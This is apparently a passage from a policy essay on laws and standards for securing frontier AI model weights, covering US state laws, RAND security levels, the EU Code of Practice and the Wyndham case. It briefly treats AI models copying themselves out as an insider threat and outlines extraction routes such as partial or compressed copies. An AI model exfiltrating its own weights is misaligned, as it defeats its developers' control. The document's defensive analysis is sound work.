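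The report has to describe whether the developer "has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section". The section contains all the framework and transparency duties, so for weights the auditor must establish that the framework describes the developer's cybersecurity practices and that the developer followed them. The auditor doesn't have to determine whether those practices would stop a capable thief. The auditor must also explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. In assessing the controls, the auditor could point out, for example, that nobody reads the access logs.

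An auditor can apply "substantially complied" if the framework is precise. Suppose the developer has promised a second approval for every copy of the weights and made 400 copies during the year. The auditor can count the approvals in the log. If ten are missing, the auditor has to decide whether 390 out of 400 is substantial compliance, a term the act does not define. A sensible auditor would look at what happened to the ten unapproved copies rather than rely on the percentage, because even one of them may be the copy that leaves the company.

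If the framework commits the developer only to "appropriate measures, proportionate to risk", the auditor has no specific controls to check. The auditor could instead test compliance with the company's internal policies, which will be more specific, but the public cannot see those policies and the developer can rewrite them without publishing anything. The auditor could also apply an outside standard to decide what counts as "appropriate", but that would in effect be a judgment of reasonableness, made by a contractor whom the developer chose. The easiest course is to accept the developer's own account of what was proportionate, which would nearly always lead to a finding of compliance.

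SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring protocols detailed enough for an outsider to verify. Illinois requires an outside auditor and New York requires detailed protocols, but neither state requires both. The two laws may partly make up for each other. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws similar enough to amount to a national compliance standard, and a company would probably publish one framework for all of them. The Illinois auditor would then test a document written in the detail New York requires.

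A favorable audit would not protect the developer from a penalty. The auditor checks for substantial compliance, but the attorney general can sue over any failure to comply with the framework, and the material deviations listed in the audit would be an obvious place to start.

### Federal bills and preemption

Congress has not enacted a weight-security duty for frontier developers, but members have proposed bills on the subject. A 2024 bill included a section headed "Cybersecurity standards for covered frontier artificial intelligence model developers". The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte with text dated July 22, 2026, starts from the same list of topics as the state laws. It would require a large developer's framework to include information on "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer.

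Unlike the state laws, the bill would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue regulations within 180 days, setting minimum requirements for frameworks on every listed topic. The Under Secretary would have to review the regulations at least once a year. The bill's text allows the regulations either to name actual controls for weights or merely to specify what a framework has to discuss.

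It would also define unauthorized access to weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Such incidents would have to be reported within 72 hours. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately toward penalties of up to $1 million, and the US attorney general could seek injunctions.

For the biggest companies, the bill would go beyond checking that a developer kept its promises. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. They would be adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a general standard much like reasonableness, and a private assessor would apply it at least every six months.

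In February 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross previewed a White House policy framework for building security into American AI technology but gave no release date, according to Mintz's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (2026).

The state laws remain in force for now, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute and Congress has not passed a law that displaces them. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) argue that New York's law adds another distinct state standard, in tension with the administration's wish for a single federal law. That is a fair criticism of the reporting deadlines, but the three states' requirements for weights hardly differ.

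The states have also planned for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can each designate a federal law or guidance document that developers can follow to satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, the designated federal law must require comparable independent audits, but following it satisfies the whole act, including the framework duty on weights.

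## What would a list of controls for model weights contain?

A legislature that wanted to go further than the three states by naming specific controls would probably start from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which supplied the terms and many of the measures in later lists. RAND wrote it to help security teams and policymakers and describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a drafter would have to decide which parts could become law.

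### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorted its 38 routes to the weights into nine categories, from running unauthorized code to bribing employees. It then asked experts to rate how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight routes were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes. RAND listed each defence under the weakest class of attacker with a real chance of using the route it blocks. A law that doesn't expect companies to stop foreign governments can therefore leave out the defences needed only against governments.

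The five security levels match the five classes.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Software updates, multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, strong encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, caps on the number of people with access, approval of copies by several people |
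| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, no phones near the weights |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Since then the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the leading AI companies, has begun to write a standard for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on the operation with up to $1 billion. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposes a national programme with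 the same goal.

RAND has also applied its levels to the methods that developers use to improve models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways of stealing these methods and point out that a company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its methods only at SL2. A company can restrict access to the file that holds its weights, but employees also remember and discuss its methods, so few of the controls below would protect them.

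RAND named eight urgent priorities in 2024 and thought most of them feasible within about a year. One is a written security plan, which the state laws now require in the form of a framework. Another is "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. This is sound engineering but hard to write into law, because a developer and an inspector could argue for a long time about whether two protections that rely on the same login system count as one layer or two. The other six priorities would be easier to write into a statute, as would two measures from RAND's detailed benchmarks, two-person approval and limits on outgoing data.

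### Controls that a law could require now

The controls that RAND's experts agreed on are a fair guide to what a law could require. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they differed mostly over details. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed fundamentally. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

**Central storage.** Under RAND's SL2, researchers may copy weights between servers if every copy has the same protection and the company either blocks other copies or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that don't run anything less secure, and employees can't make another copy. A clause could require a register of every copy and its location, which an inspector could compare with a scan of the company's storage.

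The scan can't look only for files of the expected size, because engineers can round each weight to four bits, which makes the file much smaller while the model still works decently. RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, since many models consist of partly separate sections. The clause should therefore define a copy to include compressed and partial versions. With that definition, it would probably rarely need updating, because any developer will have to keep its model somewhere. One forgotten copy on a badly protected server can defeat all the other controls, so this is probably the item to write first.

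**The list would limit how many people have access to the weights.** RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Everyone's access expires unless they renew it. An inspector can check these limits by exporting the list of permissions and counting the names, but the count has to include administrators who could grant themselves access.

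A numerical cap on how many people can access the weights is the weak part of such a list. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A statute could avoid choosing between them by requiring each developer to set a cap and explain it. A cap on people also wouldn't cover an AI agent that works inside the company with an employee's permissions. Thiergart and colleagues regard models that might copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat, but the first version of their standard has no measures specific to that threat.

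**Two-person approval.** At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each full copy of the weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the second approval, for example with an emergency command that forces a change through. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. Without the delay, a thief who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

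An inspector can count approvals in the log, as an Illinois auditor might, and can also ask an engineer to try to make a copy alone. The log will not show whether the second person read the request, although approvals that regularly arrive five seconds after the request would suggest that they did not. The two-person rule concerns people and procedure more than technology, so it should remain useful as technology changes. Thiergart and colleagues keep it in their SL5 draft, which requires two people to authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models.

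**Insider-threat programs** consist of background checks, training in how to report worrying behaviour, and closer attention to people with sensitive access. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out, in which colleagues had noticed something wrong before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. RAND's SL3 requires extensive screening every six months for anyone who can reach the weights. For those with direct access, SL4 calls for something like the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons.

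An inspector can check that the screening took place, but not whether it would have caught a well-prepared spy. Companies also lack a government's powers to investigate applicants, and US law bars most private employers from using lie-detector tests. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting and describe them as the closest private approximation to a government clearance, but they say it is an open question whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. A law could safely require the SL3 version of the program. If it required a result, such as "no hostile insiders", companies would have no way to comply.

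**Outside penetration tests.** In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it. SL2 requires an accredited outside firm to run the test. SL3 requires an elite, well-funded team with access to the system's design and code and an employee's login, so that it can act as a dishonest insider would. The team must also focus on the software that gives access to the weights.

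Those conditions belong in the legal text, because a developer could comply with a clause requiring only "an annual penetration test" by having someone test its public website. An inspector would read the report, check that the scope included the weights, and see whether the developer had fixed the faults and had them retested. Although each report may be out of date within months, the duty would go out of date more slowly than any other on this list, because good testers use current methods of attack.

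Encryption of stored weights is uncontroversial as well. RAND's 2026 table of controls for model weights includes encryption and role-based access. RAND's SL2 benchmark already specifies 256-bit encryption with the keys in a separate management system, and an inspector can confirm both in an afternoon.

### Controls that developers are still working out

**Limits on outgoing data.** A frontier model takes up a terabyte or more, so a narrow enough outgoing connection would make theft extremely slow. In one of RAND's SL3 examples, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or roughly a third of 1% of a one-terabyte model. In another example, each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, so a dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to steal a terabyte. RAND advises companies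 to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of its full size, which cuts that to about eight years.

The limit becomes much harder to keep once customers use the model. At SL4, RAND requires hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, to restrict everything leaving an isolated setup to about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes. A service that sent a billion people 1,000 characters a week would send about 52 terabytes a year, so its operator would need more than 1,000 such setups. If the limit applied to each setup separately, a thief who controlled 20 of them could in principle collect the whole file within a year.

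RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control, which some thought extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. An inspector could easily test a physical limit by trying to send out a large dummy file, but a cap in gigabytes would quickly become wrong as models grew or shrank. RAND accepts that the whole approach may fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

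**Hardened interfaces** are meant to let employees use the weights without being able to read them. RAND offers three ways to do so: software that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, a server with limited output, or a computer kept in a closed room and connected to nothing else. Certifying software is difficult because an engineer can extract all the weights by repeatedly running a program that returns just one.

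An inspector would need a list of every program that can read the weights, and should then try to extract some of the weights using an ordinary researcher's account. The list would change constantly as researchers wrote new tools. In 2024, RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gave full access to the weights. A statute that named approved programs would be obsolete within a year or so. A rule requiring developers to prevent any employee from reading out the full weights would last longer, but it would specify a result and leave the method to the developer, much like a reasonableness standard.

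**Confidential computing.** Encryption normally protects a file in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside an isolated area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, and RAND said it would have to include a key that never leaves the isolated area, protection against physical attacks on the chip, and a fixed set of approved programs that can output only the model's answers.

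In 2024 RAND called the technology not yet ready for production, and in March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a separate processor, and manufacturers' security promises for commercial chips did not cover physical attacks. Current designs also could not stop an attacker from extracting the weights by combining several permitted operations. A law that demanded everything on RAND's list would therefore have required a chip that developers could not yet buy. A law could instead require developers to turn on the protections their chips do have, and an inspector could check this from the signed record that such a chip produces of the code it is running. But the clause would need revising with each generation of chips, and new security features take years to develop.

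The SL5 draft combines all three of these controls in "weight enclaves", isolated zones within a single building where only approved code runs and a physical limit restricts outgoing data. Anything too large for the connection has to be carried out on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say this might make it impossible to train one model across distant data centers, and they have asked for better ideas. If a legislature made enclaves compulsory now, it would settle a question that their designers still consider open.

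### Official lists

The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer than any other US measure to imposing binding security conditions. It placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also let companies ship large numbers of advanced chips to data centers abroad under a general authorization if they met security conditions, such as the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest set of federal security rules for cloud services that handle unclassified government data. RAND places compliance with FedRAMP High at SL4, a demanding level. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It objected to the rule's burden on industry and its effect on relations with other countries, not to the security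 conditions themselves.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, Congress left the list of controls to the Secretary of Defense. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary must develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, and must weigh costs against benefits when setting its requirements, a test that resembles reasonableness. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the framework will then go into defense contract rules and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that assesses whether contractors protect sensitive data. Companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon would have to comply, but a developer with no defense contracts would not.

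RAND had expected the top level of CMMC to become a useful part of SL3, but the Pentagon halted the program's next phase in the summer of 2026. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that this was partly because contractors had difficulty meeting the existing standards. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September officials were still reading contractors' comments on how to reform the program. The halt is a warning for anyone who wants to make a list compulsory, because ordinary defense contractors struggled with requirements far easier than those for SL4.

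A neighbouring provision covers AI that the Pentagon itself uses. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the department 180 days, until June 2026, to adopt a security policy, and requires a report by August 31, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists unauthorized access, counterfeit parts and tampering with training data among the risks the policy has to address. More recently, a bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon impose reporting duties on large AI contractors but give them only voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

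NIST would be the natural author of a list for developers in general. It already maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and is writing "overlays" that select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to AI. NIST planned to issue the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. By October 20, 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that sorts job applications. The page's newest entry is a name change, made after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

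The overlay that matters most for weights, on security controls for AI developers, is still a proposal, so a statute could not yet tell developers to follow it. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a way to link the catalogue to earlier NIST guidance on secure development and the misuse of powerful models. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft on attacks against AI systems and ways to reduce them, with comments open until December 18, but it is a taxonomy for other standards to use and does not set required controls. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an overlay on the same NIST catalogue, so a private group has produced a detailed list for developers before NIST has.

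The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. It has 13 principles, such as keeping track of assets and securing infrastructure, and ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned it into a technical specification. The code has to suit a small firm with a customer-service chatbot as well as a frontier developer, so it contains nothing like RAND's cap of 20 people who can copy the weights. RAND also has a more general guide, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, in which Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) offer steps for reducing the main risks to an AI system but say that these do not replace compliance frameworks.

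For now, then, developers outside the defense supply chain have no official American or British list of weight controls that they must follow.

### What developers say they have reached

The frameworks that California already requires do not have to state a RAND level. Companies use their own scales, which makes their claims hard to compare.

Anthropic gave one of the more detailed accounts in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard of its own. It reported more than 100 controls, including two-person authorization for access to the weights and early limits on the rate at which data could leave the systems that held them. RAND's experts had been arguing about such limits only a year before, so a disputed control can come into use quickly. But the standard did not aim to stop the most capable state attackers, or employees who already had access to systems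 that process the weights or could request it. That exception probably covered a bribed engineer. Readers could not have learned this from the number of controls alone, and the public might learn more from a law that required developers to name the attackers they do not expect to stop than from a longer list of controls.

Google DeepMind's framework refers directly to RAND's levels and recommends higher ones as models become more capable. The recommended levels are targets for models with particular abilities, so an outsider cannot tell from them what level the company has reached.

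There is little independent evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the measures at the lower levels match good practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", and they consider SL3 achievable within recognizable corporate structures. Both statements are about protecting methods, which is harder than protecting weights, so they are mildly encouraging about weights too. The word "might" is fair because nobody outside the companies has published a check of whether these measures are in place.

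Nobody can yet claim to meet SL5 in full. Thiergart and colleagues describe parts of their draft as significant departures from current practice, and some of these are outside the developer's control. A manufacturer has to sell chips that control their own memory protection and resist physical attack before a company can install them, and a company may not be able to vet its staff to a government's standard without a government's help.

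## How does EU law combine a general duty with a list?

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a minimum level of protection, which the three American state laws do not. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, a provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the European market) must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The duty has no revenue test, so it can apply to a well-funded start-up that the state laws don't cover.

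The article does not mention weights. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists securing them as one way to protect a model and calls for protection "along the entire model lifecycle". A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own.

Like "reasonable" in SB 1047's cybersecurity clause, "adequate" describes the protection itself, not the care that went into it. The Act also uses the verb "ensure", so sensible engineering choices might not be enough. But EU law's general principle of proportionality bars authorities from imposing burdens out of proportion to their aim. Cost would therefore probably limit what "adequate" requires, much as it would have limited what "reasonable" required under SB 1047.

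The developer first judges what is adequate. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can disagree, and the Commission can fine the developer, which can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the EU. The court has not yet interpreted "adequate" for model weights. For now the best guide is a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025.

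### Attackers first, then measures

The security rules are in Commitment 6 of the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers that sign the Code promise enough protection to keep the risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release of their models "acceptable".

The commitment exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model. If open-weight models stay as close behind closed models as they are now, the commitment will lapse for most models within about a year of launch. A model that isn't exempt stays covered until its developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. For signatories, the commitment therefore clearly covers a model that customers can use but not download, whereas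 the word "unreleased" leaves this unclear in the state laws.

The signatory then writes a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its protections should withstand. The goal must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", in light of what the developer's models can do now and what it expects them to do. The requirement does not name state hackers, so they belong in the goal only if the developer expects them. A company that has warned its investors about foreign spies would struggle to argue that it doesn't. It is less clear whether a goal could cover most insiders but leave out employees with privileged access, as Anthropic's standard did in May 2025.

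Next the signatory adopts measures to meet the goal. An appendix sets 25 objectives and pairs each with one or more listed measures. These are some of them:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold them |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management on every device that stores weights, with alerts |
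| Protect weights in storage and in transit | Encryption "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security and the keys on a dedicated chip |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Reduce the risk of weights leaking through software | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output |
| Keep out insiders who seek jobs in order to steal | Background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights |
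| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems |

The signatory may phase the measures in as its models become more capable, and it may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer might keep its weights in a guarded room, on a machine with no network connection. Alerts about copying to unmanaged devices would add little there, and the developer could argue that it had met the objective by physically disabling the machine's ports. It would still have to account for every copy.

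For each listed measure it replaces, a signatory must justify the alternative in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must also describe the Security Goal, all the signatory's security measures and how they meet the goal. It must cover how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's 2024 study, which is the Code's example. It must also include any available reports from outside security reviews.

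The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except any that national security laws require. It may accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Developers must normally send an update on their most capable models at least every six months. In California, New York and Illinois, developers may redact the framework they publish and keep the original themselves.

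Adopting every listed measure does not guarantee compliance, because the signatory's measures have to be appropriate to its Security Goal, "including" the listed ones. A developer that expects state attackers would need more than the list. In Commitment 8, on who inside the company is responsible for managing risk, Samwald and colleagues included a presumption that a signatory has fulfilled one of the commitment's measures if it makes a specified set of appointments. Commitment 6 has no such presumption.

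### How the RAND benchmark came and went

The drafters started in November 2024 with a general clause that made security proportional to risk, and they asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply. In December, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required protection against well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It encouraged developers to aim for SL4 or higher if they expected state attackers. It also listed measures that signatories "will include" and suggested a target of applying all of them to every copy of the weights. The drafters said that people had asked for more concrete requirements, and that they expected feedback on the level they had picked.

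In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the required security level, "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", but turned the lists of measures into "illustrative examples". The drafters said they were responding to complaints that the security measures were too prescriptive, and that they now preferred to specify the outcome and let developers choose the method. Developers who reasonably foresaw attacks by leading state hacking groups would have had to meet at least SL4, although the draft acknowledged in an illustrative example that measures meeting SL4 did not yet exist.

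The draft also dropped the numerical targets, and a separate introduction to it, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), said readers should not expect them to return. The drafters gave a reason only in the parts on testing and monitoring models, where they said developers could game the targets. That seems right for weights too, since a target set as a percentage of known copies leaves out any the developer has forgotten.

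*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, still objected that some provisions were "overly complex, inflexible" and that others went beyond the Act.

In the final text, RAND appears only as an example of guidance that a developer might discuss in its Model Report. The March draft fixed the level of protection and left the measures open, whereas the final version lists default measures and lets the developer set the level above a minimum. The final chapter does not explain the change. One likely reason is the complaints about prescriptiveness. Another may be that the draft would have tied the EU's rules to an outside document that the EU could not revise.

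The list became looser during drafting. The second draft required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party, but the final Code calls for outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The final Code also adds "as appropriate" to the encryption measure, drops a measure to keep weights on dedicated devices, and no longer covers "associated assets" such as unpublished training methods. It adds at least one requirement that neither earlier draft mentioned, which is that signatories must periodically test the integrity of their staff.

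### What signing proves

Article 55(2) lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. But Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Even if a signatory did everything in Commitment 6, the Court of Justice could still decide that its protection was inadequate.

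The benefits of signing the Code are mostly practical. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code. Under the Act, the Commission must also take into account commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

A developer that does not sign the Code has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's, so a developer that rejects the Code's list will probably still have to explain its measures by reference to it. Such developers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

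Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign any new version. A stricter list would therefore bind only the companies that agreed to it.

A harmonized standard would have a stronger effect than the Code. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a developer that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity" for the obligations it covers. The Commission would then have to show that the developer's protection was inadequate, whereas a developer relying on the Code has to show that it was adequate. An American safe harbor also rewards a company for following a named standard, but the European presumption concerns whether the company broke the law at all. The effect would depend on the standard's text, since requiring two people to approve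 every copy of the weights would give Article 55 a specific requirement that the Code lacks, while requiring only "appropriate access controls" would let developers gain the presumption by doing very little.

### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to weights. Meta and the main Chinese developers are not on the list.

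The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but the dates for general-purpose models did not change. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

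The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, whereas the maximum in New York and Illinois is $3 million per violation.

The AI Office's powers are better suited to checking whether a model is dangerous than whether its weights are secure. Testing a model shows what it can do but not who can copy its weights, so for weight security the office depends mainly on documents and answers from the developer. It has few people to read them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

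The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This could matter more for weights than the requests, since an engineer may know about an unregistered copy that the company's report leaves out. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine or a decision about weight security.

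The General FAQ gives the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6 as an example of something signatories may need time to implement, and it includes a promise to treat signatories that are late in doing so as acting in good faith. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its work lines up with the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, but that is the company's own account.

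Official guidance has so far covered other parts of the Code, not Commitment 6. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on Commitment 8. It interprets the wording in light of the Act's purpose and practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. A similar report on Commitment 6 would be at least as useful, because Commitment 8 was already among the more specific parts of the chapter.

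### Is "adequate" now checkable?

An inspector could check some of the measures directly, such as the registry of copies, the encryption, and whether anyone has reviewed the list of authorized people in the past six months. A developer that skipped one of these measures without replacing it would be breaking its commitment, and nobody would have to debate what a careful company does. Under the American state laws, a breach can be established this way only if the developer itself has promised the measure.

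The controls most useful against a bribed engineer are vaguer. The Code tells signatories to limit the number of people with direct access to the weights but gives no number. It suggests limiting the rate of output without saying how much may leave, and it does not mention approval by two people. Tests by simulated attackers should be "frequent". An auditor would have to supply a standard for each of these, as the Illinois auditor will have to do when a framework is vague.

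The Act and the Code describe only in general terms how strong an attacker the protection should withstand. The Act requires "adequate" protection, which the Code explains as protection that keeps the risk "acceptable". Each signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and those criteria are open to challenge. According to the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", but nobody has yet defined the state of the art for weights.

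CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account of what the EU expects from frontier developers and a minimum standard of practice. That is fair for the basic measures. For the rest, I think the Code's main achievement is to make each developer say which attackers it is defending against and justify its choices to a regulator before a model goes on sale. Under SB 1047, much of that justification would have waited until the attorney general sued.

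It also gives the AI Office material that a court would lack. Once most of the leading developers have filed unredacted reports, the office can see which of them plan for state attackers and which measures are common, and it can ask the others why they do less. The office could use this to clarify what "adequate" means without waiting for a model to be stolen. But the reports are confidential, and developers can't follow a standard they can't see, so the office would have to publish what it learned in some general form.

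## Is "reasonable security" too vague to enforce?

American companies have complained for more than a decade that they cannot follow an unwritten security standard, and two federal appeals courts have given them different answers. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sue a hotel company over its failure to protect customers' data. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order telling a medical laboratory to run a "reasonably designed" security program. Both cases arose under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices but does not mention security.

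### Wyndham and fair notice

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 hotels and ran a network that connected them. According to the FTC's complaint, hackers got in three times in under two years. In April 2008 they broke into a Phoenix hotel's network and guessed logins until they reached an administrator's account on Wyndham's own network. They sent data on more than 500,000 accounts to a domain in Russia. In March 2009 they returned through an administrator's account and took the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed two months later, when customers complained about fraudulent charges. In late 2009 the hackers took the card details of about 69,000 customers from 28 hotels, and Wyndham learned of it from a credit card company. The three breaches led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

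The FTC alleged that Wyndham hotels stored card numbers in readable text, that one hotel system had "micros" as both user name and password, and that another hotel's operating system had gone more than three years without a security update. Wyndham replied that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime, and that the FTC would next be suing supermarkets that were sloppy about banana peels. The judges answered that a supermarket with enough peels on the floor for 619,000 customers to fall would hardly deserve immunity. A company can be liable for harm from a crime that it could foresee and made easier, and the same reasoning would apply to a developer who argued that it was the victim when its weights were stolen.

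Wyndham also argued that it lacked fair notice of what the law required. Criminal laws must be the clearest, while a civil law that regulates business fails only if it is so vague that it amounts to "no rule or standard at all". Wyndham demanded much more clarity, claiming a right to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC required.

Courts had used that phrase mainly when deferring to an agency's reading of the law. An agency may choose a stricter reading than a court would, and may change it after an election, so a company cannot predict the result by studying the statute. Courts that deferred therefore expected agencies to give clearer warning. But Wyndham had insisted, seven times by the judges' count, that the FTC had issued nothing on security that deserved deference, and the judges accepted this. With no agency reading to defer to, a court would interpret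 Section 5 itself, and Wyndham had a right only to fair notice of what the statute meant.

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The Third Circuit read this as a cost-benefit test, which weighs the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers. Suppose a firewall would add $100,000 a year to customers' bills and cut the yearly chance of a $10 million fraud from 10% to 5%. It would prevent an average of $500,000 in fraud losses a year, so a hotel chain without it is probably breaking the law.

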